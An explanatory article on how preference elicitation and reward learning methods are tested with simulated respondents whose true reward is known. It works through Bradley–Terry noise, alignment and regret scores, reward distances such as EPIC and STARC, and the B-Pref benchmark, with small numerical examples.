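# Known rewards in simulated-user tests of preference elicitation methods

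## Why only a simulated respondent has a known reward

Preference elicitation means asking someone questions to learn what they want. News sites do it to recommend articles, and roboticists do it so that a robot arm will carry a cup of coffee the way its owner likes. An elicitation method is a procedure for choosing questions and using the answers to estimate what the respondent wants. A good method needs few questions, since people tire of answering.

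The natural way to show that a preference elicitation method works is to compare what it learned with what the respondent really wanted, but nobody has a record of a real person's true preferences. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give this as the reason researchers use simulated respondents, which are programs that answer the questions in place of a person, following preferences the experimenter has chosen. Much of the disagreement over how to test elicitation methods arises because the experimenter knows the true preferences of a simulated respondent but not those of a person.

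### Rewards, queries and estimates

A reward function gives every option a number, higher for options the respondent likes more. Researchers in this field usually build it as a weighted sum of features, a feature being some measurable property of the option. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, worked with news articles and with features such as whether an article discusses science. A cut-down version with two features is enough to show the main ideas. Let each article have a value for science content and a value for local interest, and let one reader weight them 3 and 1. The reward of an article is then

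r(article) = 3 × science + 1 × local

or, in general, r(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of feature values and w the list of weights. A piece about black holes, with science 1 and local 0, earns 3. A report on the town council, with science 0 and local 1, earns 1. The weights (3, 1) define this reader's true reward, the function that generates the answers and that the elicitation method never sees.

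A query is a single question to the respondent. Most often it shows two options and asks which is better, though Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of them. To simulate an answer, or to learn from one, a researcher also needs a response model: a rule giving the probability of each answer for a given reward and question. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that the respondent picks option a over option b at

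P(a over b) = exp(β r(a)) / (exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b)))

This equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(a) − r(b)))), so only the difference in reward matters. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the respondent picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the respondent picks at random, and as β → ∞ the respondent always picks the option with the higher reward, however small the difference (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *B-Pref*). In between, the respondent makes more errors when the rewards are closer. The difference in reward between black holes and the town council is 2, so the reader picks black holes about 73% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1, and practically always at β = 5.

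In the formula, β appears only multiplied by the reward, so a reader with weights (3, 1) and β = 1 has exactly the same answer probabilities as a reader with weights (6, 2) and β = 0.5. No number of choices can tell these two readers apart. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which teaches a robot arm to carry objects across a cluttered table, caps the length of the weight vector at 1. When β is unknown, choices can reveal only the ratio between the weights, or how much local interest the reader would give up for a bit more science.

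A method learns by using the formula in reverse, to infer the weights from the reader's choices. Suppose it allows for only two possible readers, one with weights (2, 0), who cares only about science, and one with weights (0, 2), who cares only about local news, and starts with even odds on them. The reader picks black holes over the council. At β = 1 the science lover would do that 88% of the time and the local-news lover 12% of the time, so the odds move to 88 against 12. A choice between an article with both features and an article with neither would have left the odds unchanged, because both readers would be equally likely to pick the first. Many methods therefore compute how much uncertainty about the weights each possible query would remove on average, and ask the one that would remove the most. They also consider many candidate weight vectors instead of two, and use the average of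 the candidates after the last answer as the estimate.

Suppose two methods question the simulated reader whose true weights are (3, 1). One method returns the estimate A = (1, 1), in which science and local interest attract the reader equally. The other returns B = (3, −1), which has the correct science weight but treats local interest as something the reader avoids. An experimenter who wrote down (3, 1) beforehand can measure how far off A and B are. If the reader were a person, the experimenter would have A, B and a record of answers, but no true weights to compare the estimates with.

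### The same test on a program and on a person

| Step | Simulated respondent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The experimenter draws true weights | No counterpart: the person arrives with preferences that nobody has written down |
| 2 | The method chooses a query | The same |
| 3 | A program computes the answer from the true weights and the response model | The person looks at the options and answers |
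| 4 | The method updates its estimate and goes back to step 2 until the queries run out | The same |
| 5 | The experimenter compares the estimate with the true weights | The experimenter collects further choices or ratings and compares the estimate with those |

A human study cannot copy the step of drawing the weights before anyone asks a question. That step is the only reason the last row differs.

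Wilde and colleagues tested both simulated and human respondents in one paper. Their simulation used a driving task with ten features and 71 randomly drawn weight vectors. They ran each vector under four assumptions about how readily a respondent pushes the slider to its end, for a total of 284 runs per method. They could then compute how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones, and how much reward the robot would collect by acting on what it had learned. Such measures are called recovery scores because they compare the learned reward, or the behaviour it leads to, with the true reward.

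In the human studies, a robot served drinks, and 18 people in one experiment and 14 in another answered ten queries for each method. The researchers then showed each participant the robot movement that the learned reward ranked highest and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also asked ten more queries, chosen at random, and measured the probability that the learned model gave to the participants' answers. Researchers use these proxy scores because the true reward is unknown. According to an appendix to the paper, the scores computed from true weights are "not applicable in user studies".

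The human protocol for news articles is similar. Handa and colleagues had participants answer a method's questions for five minutes and then choose between the articles in each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. They scored the method on how well it predicted those choices.

Drawing the weights determines both the correct answers and the kind of people the experiment simulates. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) sets each weight at a power of ten, with the exponent drawn at random between −2 and 2, so one feature can matter ten thousand times as much as another. Its respondents have β = 1, may say they are indifferent when two explanations are close in reward, and have a 10% chance of giving the wrong label however far apart the options are. A method that does well in this test has done well on simulated people with uneven preferences and a specific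 pattern of errors, which may not match any real population.

Asking participants for their weights outright may not fill the gap on the human side, because people's stated preferences can conflict with their choices. Handa and colleagues tried a similar approach, in which participants ranked the features by importance and two different rules turned the rankings into weights, but the weights predicted the participants' own choices poorly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, report a participant who wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu.

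People may have exact weights that they cannot report, or they may have no such weights. Wilde and colleagues allow that people may attend to features outside the researcher's list, follow no linear function, or be unsure. Researchers can therefore only assume that a person has a hidden weight vector. They know that a simulated respondent has one because the experimenter put it there, and the program computes its answers from that vector and has no other preferences.

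### Formulas and written profiles

So far the simulated respondent has been a formula. The other common kind is a language model that acts out a written profile. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds to test a method that finds the reply a user likes best in a fixed pool by asking the user to compare pairs. In one food test, the respondent was a pair of weights, for spiciness and for how plant-based a dish is, drawn at random from a circle of radius 3. A program computed the answers from these weights, with or without Bradley–Terry noise. In other tests, on topics including travel destinations and video-game art, the respondent was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, given a few lines describing a person, such as a 36-year-old who grew up with classic platform games and likes heroes with some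 retro charm. The researchers then recruited 960 people. Half answered the method's questions, and half answered questions from a simpler method that picks its pairs at random. Within each group, half played a persona and the rest answered with their own preferences.

When a formula generates the answers, the experimenter knows the exact probability of every answer to every possible query. A written profile has no weight vector, so the experimenter can only find out how the language model turns the text into a choice by asking it to choose. Profiles also vary in where they come from and how strictly they determine the answers. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) has the model look for each answer in a user profile and reply "I don't know" when the profile does not contain one. *PRISM-X* (2026) bases its profiles on real participants'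 demographics and their own descriptions of their values, so that each person in the human study has a counterpart simulated by GPT-4o. Whether this kind of text counts as a known reward is debatable.

### Three families of method

The methods under test vary as much as the respondents do. In the family closest to the two-feature example, researchers fix a list of features in advance and design a rule for choosing queries, such as picking the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. In one task from Merker and colleagues, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and each query shows two possible arm movements. The features include the distance from the cup to a laptop and how upright the cup stays. Counting those for objects that serve only as distractions, the task has eight features, so the estimate consists of eight numbers.

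Neural reward models don't need a list of features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated locomotion, and trained agents to do what people preferred. As Lee and colleagues describe the technique, a neural network outputs a reward for each moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards replaces the weighted sum of features in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices the respondent made. Meanwhile, an agent learns to get as much of this reward as it can. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of a person's time for some new behaviours. What the network learns about the respondent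 is stored in its internal parameters, none of which corresponds to a feature such as "science content".

In the remaining family, a language model writes its own questions. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to interview people about the articles they like to read. In one version it invented an article and asked whether the person would want to read it, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open questions about hobbies and reading habits. GPT-4 then read the transcript and predicted the person's answers about articles that had not come up. This method uses no reward function. The families can overlap. Handa and colleagues had GPT-4 propose ten features and word the questions, but used a calculation over weights to decide what to ask.

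What a method returns limits how it can be scored. An experimenter can compare weight vectors only if the method returns weights, and only if those weights belong to the same features as the true ones. If the method returns a neural network, the experimenter has to look at the behaviour it leads to, and if it returns a transcript, at the choices a language model predicts from it. A comparison across families of methods therefore needs a score that can be computed for every family, and only some families produce an estimate like A or B.

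### Three positions on how to test

Some researchers score against a known reward and accept that the respondent is artificial. Lee and colleagues did this in their benchmark because testing every candidate algorithm on people would take too long.

Others want the methods tested on people, even though a person's true reward is unknown. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which uses both simulated and human respondents, warns that simulated feedback alone may produce models that cannot handle the inconsistencies and biases of human feedback.

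Some studies compromise by recruiting people and telling them what to prefer. *CRED* (2026) uses task instructions that define a linear reward, and Merker and colleagues told 12 participants to favour movements that keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the human. People give the answers and the experimenter still has a known reward for comparison, but the preferences are assigned rather than the participants' own.

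Many papers combine two of these approaches, so the dispute is mostly over which result to believe when the two disagree, and that depends on several questions of fact. If an estimate can be close to the true weights and still lead to poor behaviour, or be far from them and lead to good behaviour, then knowing the weights is less useful than it seems. If people depart from the Bradley–Terry formula in ways that hurt one family of methods more than another, the method that does best in simulation may not do best with people. A method can also get a good proxy score by predicting a handful of further choices without having learned much about what the person wants. People answering for an assigned goal may be more consistent than they are about their own tastes, or less consistent if they lose track of the instructions.

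## The case for simulation: scores computed against the true reward

The first advantage of a simulated respondent is that its true reward is known. Even Wilde and Alonso-Mora, who criticise the usual scores at length, hold that researchers cannot develop efficient learning algorithms without a known true reward.

Simulation also saves time. PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested in their benchmark, B-Pref, could use up to 20,000 answers in a single run on a robot-arm task. At five seconds an answer, a person would need about 28 hours, and the researchers repeated their runs ten times. A program answers as soon as it has added up the rewards, but the experiments still take computing time. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), who simulated feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* "to enable larger-scale environments and ensure reproducibility", estimate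 that repeating all their experiments would take about 500 hours on a machine with four graphics processors.

Simulated answers are also repeatable. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) compares methods that choose which of six tutoring styles to show a student. Every method is tested on the same students and questions in the same order, and each round uses the same random number for every method to determine the student's choice. Two methods that show the same pair of answers in the same order therefore get the same reply, so luck accounts for much less of any difference between their scores. A human study cannot repeat answers this way, because someone who has answered one method's questions has already thought about their preferences when the next method starts.

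The experimenter can also change one thing about the respondent and hold the rest fixed. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) studied two methods for learning how someone wants a car to drive. One showed pairs of trajectories and asked which was better, and the other also asked which feature mattered most to the choice. The researchers used one rationality coefficient to generate the answers and a separate one for the method's assumption about the respondent. With this setup, an experimenter can make respondents careless and either give the method the correct coefficient or have it assume they make no mistakes. Experimenters can vary whole populations in the same way. The simulator that Puech and colleagues built includes a population whose members have nothing in common, to check that a method that learns from earlier users does no harm when those users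 are a poor guide to the next one.

Varying one flaw at a time assumes that the flaw stays the same when the method changes. Basu and colleagues ran a small pilot with real users to find realistic values of β. To their surprise, they estimated 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when people also named a feature. The second method chose pairs that differed in very few features, which may have made the comparisons easier. They then simulated noisier respondents for one method than for the other, a difference that a test with a single β for every method would have left out.

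### Scores that compare weights

Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the true weights w:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For the estimate A = (1, 1) and true weights (3, 1), the top is 3 + 1 = 4 and the bottom is √2 × √10, or about 4.47, so the alignment is 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. Multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, which suits weights learned from choices. The score does need learned weights.

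Mean squared weight error averages the squared differences over the n features:

error = (1/n) × Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)²

A is wrong by 2 on science and by 0 on local interest, so its error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Doubling A from (1, 1) to (2, 2) lowers the error to 1, although the ranking of articles stays the same. The error therefore means little until the experimenter scales A and the true reward vector to the same length. With both at length 1, A's error is 0.11. At that length the error equals 2(1 − alignment)/n, so for a single pair of vectors it gives no information beyond the alignment.

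Both scores grade a single best guess. Many methods end with a probability for each of many candidate weight vectors, and two methods with the same best guess can differ in how sure they are of it. Basu and colleagues therefore also recorded the posterior probability of the true weights, meaning the probability that the method gives them after the last answer. Suppose a method finishes with these beliefs about the reader:

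| Candidate weights | Probability | Alignment with (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| (1, 3) | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The posterior probability of the true weights is only 0.3, but the most probable candidate, (2, 1), describes almost the same reader. If the candidates filled a continuous space, any single point would have probability zero. Basu and colleagues deal with this by adding up the probability of all the weights whose dot product with the true weights exceeds 0.9. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the same as the alignment. Here the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The 0.9 cut-off is a convention, and estimate A, with an alignment of 0.89, just misses it. Both scores require probabilities over weights, so they can't be computed for a method that produces only a point estimate or a transcript.

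The 2018 experiment scored methods against 20 true weight vectors over seven driving features, with budgets of up to 40 queries. When respondents never erred, asking about features as well as trajectories beat plain comparison on the posterior probability of the true weights, the probability near them, the dot product and the regret. The evidence was strongest for the posterior probability of the true weights and weakest for the dot product (p = 0.02).

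### Scores that compare choices

The other way to grade an estimate is to act on it. Let x* be the option in some set with the highest true reward, and let x′ be the option that the learned reward ranks highest. With r as the true reward,

absolute regret = r(x*) − r(x′)

relative reward = r(x′) / r(x*)

Suppose a reader can get one of two articles, the first with features (1, 0) and the second with features (0.5, 1). Under the true weights, they are worth 3 and 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the reader wants the first. Under estimate A, they are worth 1 and 1.5, so the second is chosen. The reader gets 2.5 instead of 3, a regret of 0.5 and a relative reward of 0.83. Some papers report 1 minus the relative reward, here 0.17, as relative regret.

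Some changes to the true reward don't matter to the reader but still affect the two scores, in different ways. Doubling the true weights doubles the regret and leaves the relative reward at 0.83. Adding 10 to the reward of every article leaves the regret at 0.5 but raises the relative reward to 12.5/13, or 0.96. A ratio can also be misleading when rewards can be negative. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that researchers invert the ratio when rewards are negative, or normalise first when rewards take both signs.

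Neither score needs learned weights. The experimenter needs only the true reward, a set of options and the option that the learned reward selects, so the learned reward could be a neural network. But the result depends on the set of options. When the options are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), A picks the article the reader wants and the regret is zero. Basu and colleagues averaged regret over several road scenes for this reason. A's alignment is 0.89 whichever options are used, so scores on weights and scores on choices can disagree.

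For an agent that learns a long task, such as walking, choosing an option means carrying out a whole course of behaviour. Its return is the total reward it collects in one attempt. Lee and colleagues score a method by its normalised return:

normalised return = (average true return after training on the learned reward) / (average true return after training on the true reward)

The denominator of the score is the result that the same training procedure achieves with the true reward, so a hard task does not count against the preference learning. Training on the true reward may itself fall short of the best possible behaviour, so the score can exceed 1. Computing the score requires training two agents and having a true reward that a computer can evaluate at every step. On the robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues instead measured how often the arm succeeded.

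These scores all grade a method after the questions have ended. Puech and colleagues grade it along the way. Their tutoring system must show two answers to ask which is better, and a student who reads two bad answers has lost something. Their strong regret counts both shortfalls:

strong regret = 2u(best) − u(first shown) − u(second shown)

where u is the student's utility, another name for reward. If three articles are worth 3, 2.5 and 1 to the reader, showing the two worst costs 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. Showing the two best costs 0.5, and no method can do better, since it has to show two different articles. The researchers subtract that unavoidable part and report how much of the remaining regret from random pairs a method removes. Only someone who knows the utility of every option, including those never shown, can compute this floor.

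### Distances between reward functions

A neural reward model has no feature weights to compare with the true ones. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and the reward function assigns a number to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Most researchers test a learned reward by training a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on it and measuring how much true reward the policy earns. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and shows that it can make a correct reward look bad, if the training fails, or a wrong reward look good. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent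 goes to C, which the user likes least.

Comparing the two functions number by number avoids the training but brings back the problem of scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it can be any distance apart even though they rank all policies identically. Conversely, weights of (0.003, 0.001) and (−0.003, −0.001) are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

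A second harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, and γ = 1, a robot gains an extra 5 when it enters the kitchen from the hall and loses 5 when it goes back. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, except for a term fixed by the starting state and a term for the final state, which discounting shrinks towards zero. The best policy therefore stays the same. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping.

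Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both differences before it measures anything. It first replaces each reward R by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random and E is the average over them. If someone has shaped R, the transition itself contains −Φ(s), and the term −R(s, A, S′) adds Φ(s) back. The term γR(s′, A, S′) likewise cancels γΦ(s′), and the last term removes what is left. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions and computes

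distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its correlation with another reward, so the distance does not depend on scale. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposed ones. The news example has no sequences of states, so the distance depends only on the correlation. If science content and local interest vary independently and equally across articles, the correlation ρ equals the alignment, 0.89, and A's distance from the true reward is 0.23.

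EPIC distance predicted training success fairly well in a maze task, where an agent steers a point around a wall. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one produced agents with true returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced agents with true returns of −27 and −31. The gap persisted after the researchers moved the wall. They also proved an upper limit on regret that is proportional to the distance, provided the sample covers the transitions the best policies make.

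A reward's measured distance from the true reward depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a false goal in a spot that a randomly wandering agent rarely visits. On transitions from such an agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward, yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30. Adding transitions from an expert raised the distance to 0.40.

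Covering everything causes trouble of another sort. EPIC pairs up states at random, so it asks a learned reward about transitions that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data resembled that, and the network's output there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment:

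C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. Shaping still cancels. Some pairs in the last term are still slightly unrealistic, but they are much closer to possible movements than EPIC's pairs are.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes a third kind of harmless difference. If an action leads to a win half the time, paying 10 for the win and nothing otherwise has the same expected value as paying 5 either way. Skalse and colleagues take three steps. They replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping or by such reallocation, divide by its size, and measure the distance between the results. In one version the representative is

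c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the reward that some fixed policy would collect from s onwards. They prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and that it bounds worst-case regret from above and from below. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since in some environments nothing the agent does makes any difference. STARC escapes this because it applies to one environment at a time.

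Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC. With an unlucky choice of size measure, the correlation for an EPIC-style distance fell to 0.05. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, STARC produced a usable ranking, putting four alternative rewards in the expected order, but its distance estimates were not reliable enough to use. It estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct answer is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this error to sampling noise.

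*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) raises the more practical objection that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most transitions are missing from the sample. A 10 × 10 grid, for example, has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. STARC needs the values V, which can take about as much compute to calculate as the policy training that these distances were meant to avoid. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds more averaging terms to EPIC's formula to handle missing transitions.

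These distances can measure how much a method recovered only if one of the two functions compared is the true reward. Gleave and colleagues concede that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. For the same reason, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) did not use EPIC, DARD or STARC when they worked with human preferences in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*.

### B-Pref and its six teachers

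Before B-Pref, most tests of preference-based reinforcement learning used a respondent who always picked the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic and too kind to the algorithms. In 2021 they published a program, SimTeacher, that can go wrong in several ways. Shown two clips, it first checks whether both earn so little reward that it should decline to answer. It then checks whether the two are close enough to declare a tie. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry formula, and finally it reverses that preference with a small probability ε. Each of the six teachers in the benchmark is one setting of this program:

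| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more true reward | β → ∞ |
| Stoc | Errs more often when the clips are close | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses one answer in ten, however large the difference | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Declines when both clips are poor | skip threshold above 0 |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the clips are close | tie threshold above 0 |
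| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | discount of 0.9 per step |

Each of the other teachers differs from Oracle in only one respect, so an experimenter can "isolate the individual effects". The Myopic setting is stronger than it looks, because in a clip of 50 steps the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight, and the final ten steps carry about two thirds of the total. The Skip and Equal thresholds are a tenth of the reward that the agent currently earns over a clip of that length, so they rise as the agent improves. Lee and colleagues scaled these thresholds because tasks differ in the size of their rewards, but they left β at 1 throughout. Since β multiplies the reward, Stoc's choices are more random on a task with small rewards than on one with large rewards.

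B-Pref tested two algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, so that the early clips are varied enough to be worth comparing, and it relabels old experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE had the higher normalised return in most cases. Both algorithms did fairly well with the simulated respondents Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Doing well with a perfect respondent therefore did not reliably predict doing well with one who sometimes gives the wrong answer. Softening the labels during training, a common remedy for such errors, helped only slightly.

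On the benchmark's four-legged walking task, teachers that declined to answer or declared ties were, surprisingly, more useful than Oracle, which always chose. On the same task, asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain worked better than asking about random pairs, even though the Equal teacher answered more of those queries with a tie.

Lee and colleagues do not present any single teacher as a model of a person, and they suggest combining several flaws to make the simulation more realistic. The benchmark does not test whether a learned reward still works after the environment changes, and EPIC was designed to detect rewards that fail in this way.

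### What later benchmarks keep and change

More recent benchmarks keep the hidden reward and change the rest of the design. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses a typical hidden reward, which generates Bradley–Terry labels for controlled datasets and which the agent never sees, in training or afterwards. In one setting, the respondent compares two single actions in the same state instead of two clips, and its answers are based on how much each action helps or hurts in the long run.

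Metz and colleagues simulated a wider range of feedback, generating six kinds from the same true reward in ten environments: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. To test errors fairly across the six kinds, they used a single noise setting to control the size of the disturbance in each. In a simulated running task, the group scores held up best as noise rose, and moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent. They regard their noise model as a simple assumption and call for human studies to find realistic values for each kind of feedback.

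Puech and colleagues simulated a sequence of users instead of a single respondent. In their numerical simulator, 300 users arrive in turn and each answers 20 questions, with β at 4 or 12. The linear reward and the Bradley–Terry formula hold exactly. In a second test, a language model plays students. These students have no built-in reward, so the researchers fit one to the model's choice probabilities and score against that. On new topics and new students, their method removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret of random pairs.

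B-Pref's Mistake teacher is equally likely to err on any pair. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) challenge this design in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that people's errors depend on what they are looking at, for instance when two clips are nearly alike. They start from a simulated teacher that answers according to the true return and reverse 10% to 40% of its answers under various rules. One rule makes a reversal more likely the more similar the clips are. Another reverses the answers to the pairs where the reward model is least certain, which are also the pairs an uncertainty-based method is most likely to ask about.

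They then compared RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong answers, with methods that have no such filter. Some of the new rules badly hurt RIME's performance, and in most settings an unfiltered method did better. On one walking task, though, RIME did better with errors linked to the force of the movements than with purely random ones. RIME's designers had built it for random errors, so a benchmark with only a Mistake teacher would have tested it on the kind of error it handles best.

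## Whether a good recovery score means good behaviour

An experimenter who knows the true reward still has to choose a score, and two reasonable scores can favour different estimates. For the earlier news reader with true weights (3, 1), the estimate A = (1, 1) has an alignment of 0.89, while B = (3, −1) has a lower alignment of (9 − 1)/(√10 × √10) = 0.80. But B has lower regret in the earlier choice between articles with features (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). It gives them values of 3 and 0.5 and so selects the first, which the reader also prefers, for a regret of 0, compared with 0.5 for A.

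If the second article has features (0.9, 1) instead, the reader prefers it, because it is worth 3.7 and the first is worth 3. A now picks the second article, but B still picks the first, so the reader loses 0.7.

| Estimate | Alignment | Regret, (1, 0) or (0.5, 1) | Regret, (1, 0) or (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B = (3, −1) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.7 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora argue that both regret columns and the alignment column can be misleading. An experimenter cannot tell from scores on weights how well a robot will behave in any particular task, and scores on behaviour in one task may not carry over to another.

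### Equal alignment, unequal paths

Their smallest example is a robot that crosses a flat area at constant speed, following straight lines and arcs (a Dubins path), and can choose how tightly to turn, within limits. The reward penalises two features of a path, its length and its jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Jerk stands for discomfort or risk. The simulated user weights the two features equally, at 0.5 each. One estimate puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on jerk, and the other reverses those weights. Their errors are equal in size and opposite in direction, so both estimates have an alignment of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01.

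In the first task, where the best path has a reward of −5.84, the estimate that favours low jerk has a regret of 0.08 and the one that favours short paths has a regret of 0.52. When the goal is moved for the second task, the regrets become 0.17 and 0 respectively, so choosing the estimate with the lower regret in the first task would mean using the worse one in the second.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove two theorems about the worst case. The first is that an alignment below 1 puts no limit on regret, however close to 1 it is. The second is that even if an estimate earns a high share of the possible reward in a training task, in some test tasks it is guaranteed no more than a relative reward of zero.

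The unlimited loss in the first theorem requires rewards that can grow without limit. Suppose instead that both weight vectors have length 1 and that the feature lists of any two options are at most a distance D apart. The estimate rates its own choice at least as highly as the user's favourite, so any loss must come from the difference between the two weight vectors. That gives a ceiling:

regret ≤ √(2(1 − alignment)) × D

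The ceiling is 0.2D at an alignment of 0.98 and still 0.045D at 0.999. Because of the square root, it falls slowly as alignment rises, so a method has to recover the weights almost perfectly before alignment alone guarantees good behaviour.

### Why reward moves in steps

Regret can change sharply when alignment barely changes, because regret depends only on which option the user receives, and many different weights select the same option. An estimate picks (1, 0) over (0.5, 1) whenever its local weight is less than half its science weight. The estimates (2, 0.99) and (2, 1.01) both have an alignment of 0.99 with the reader's true weights, but the first has no regret and the second has a regret of 0.5. B is much further from the true weights than either, but it still picks (1, 0) because its local weight is less than half its science weight.

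A robot that chooses from a finite list of paths behaves the same way. Each path is best for a whole region of weights, so the user's reward stays constant as the estimate moves within a region and jumps when it crosses a border. Similar steps in reward appear when movement is continuous. If an obstacle blocks the way, a wide range of weights leads to the same tight path around one side, and the planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

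In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car that could steer and accelerate continuously. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

### How closely the scores agree

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested whether these problems arise outside constructed examples by comparing the scores in three planning problems: the path-planning robot, with a third feature for closeness to people; a driving simulation with four features; and a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features. For each problem, they drew 100 random weight vectors, used some as the true weights of simulated users, and treated all 100 as estimates that a method might have returned. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 combinations of user and task.

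| Problem | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in training and in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The figures are mean Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The individual correlations varied widely between users and tasks. In driving, the correlation between alignment and relative reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. Some tasks were so easy that almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 led to nearly the maximum reward. For one path-planning user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 still led to rewards far below the best.

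The results for training and testing are less bleak than the Pearson figures suggest. Someone comparing estimates mostly needs to know whether their order carries over from training to testing. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, averaged 0.76 for driving, 0.80 for serving drinks and 0.45 for path planning.

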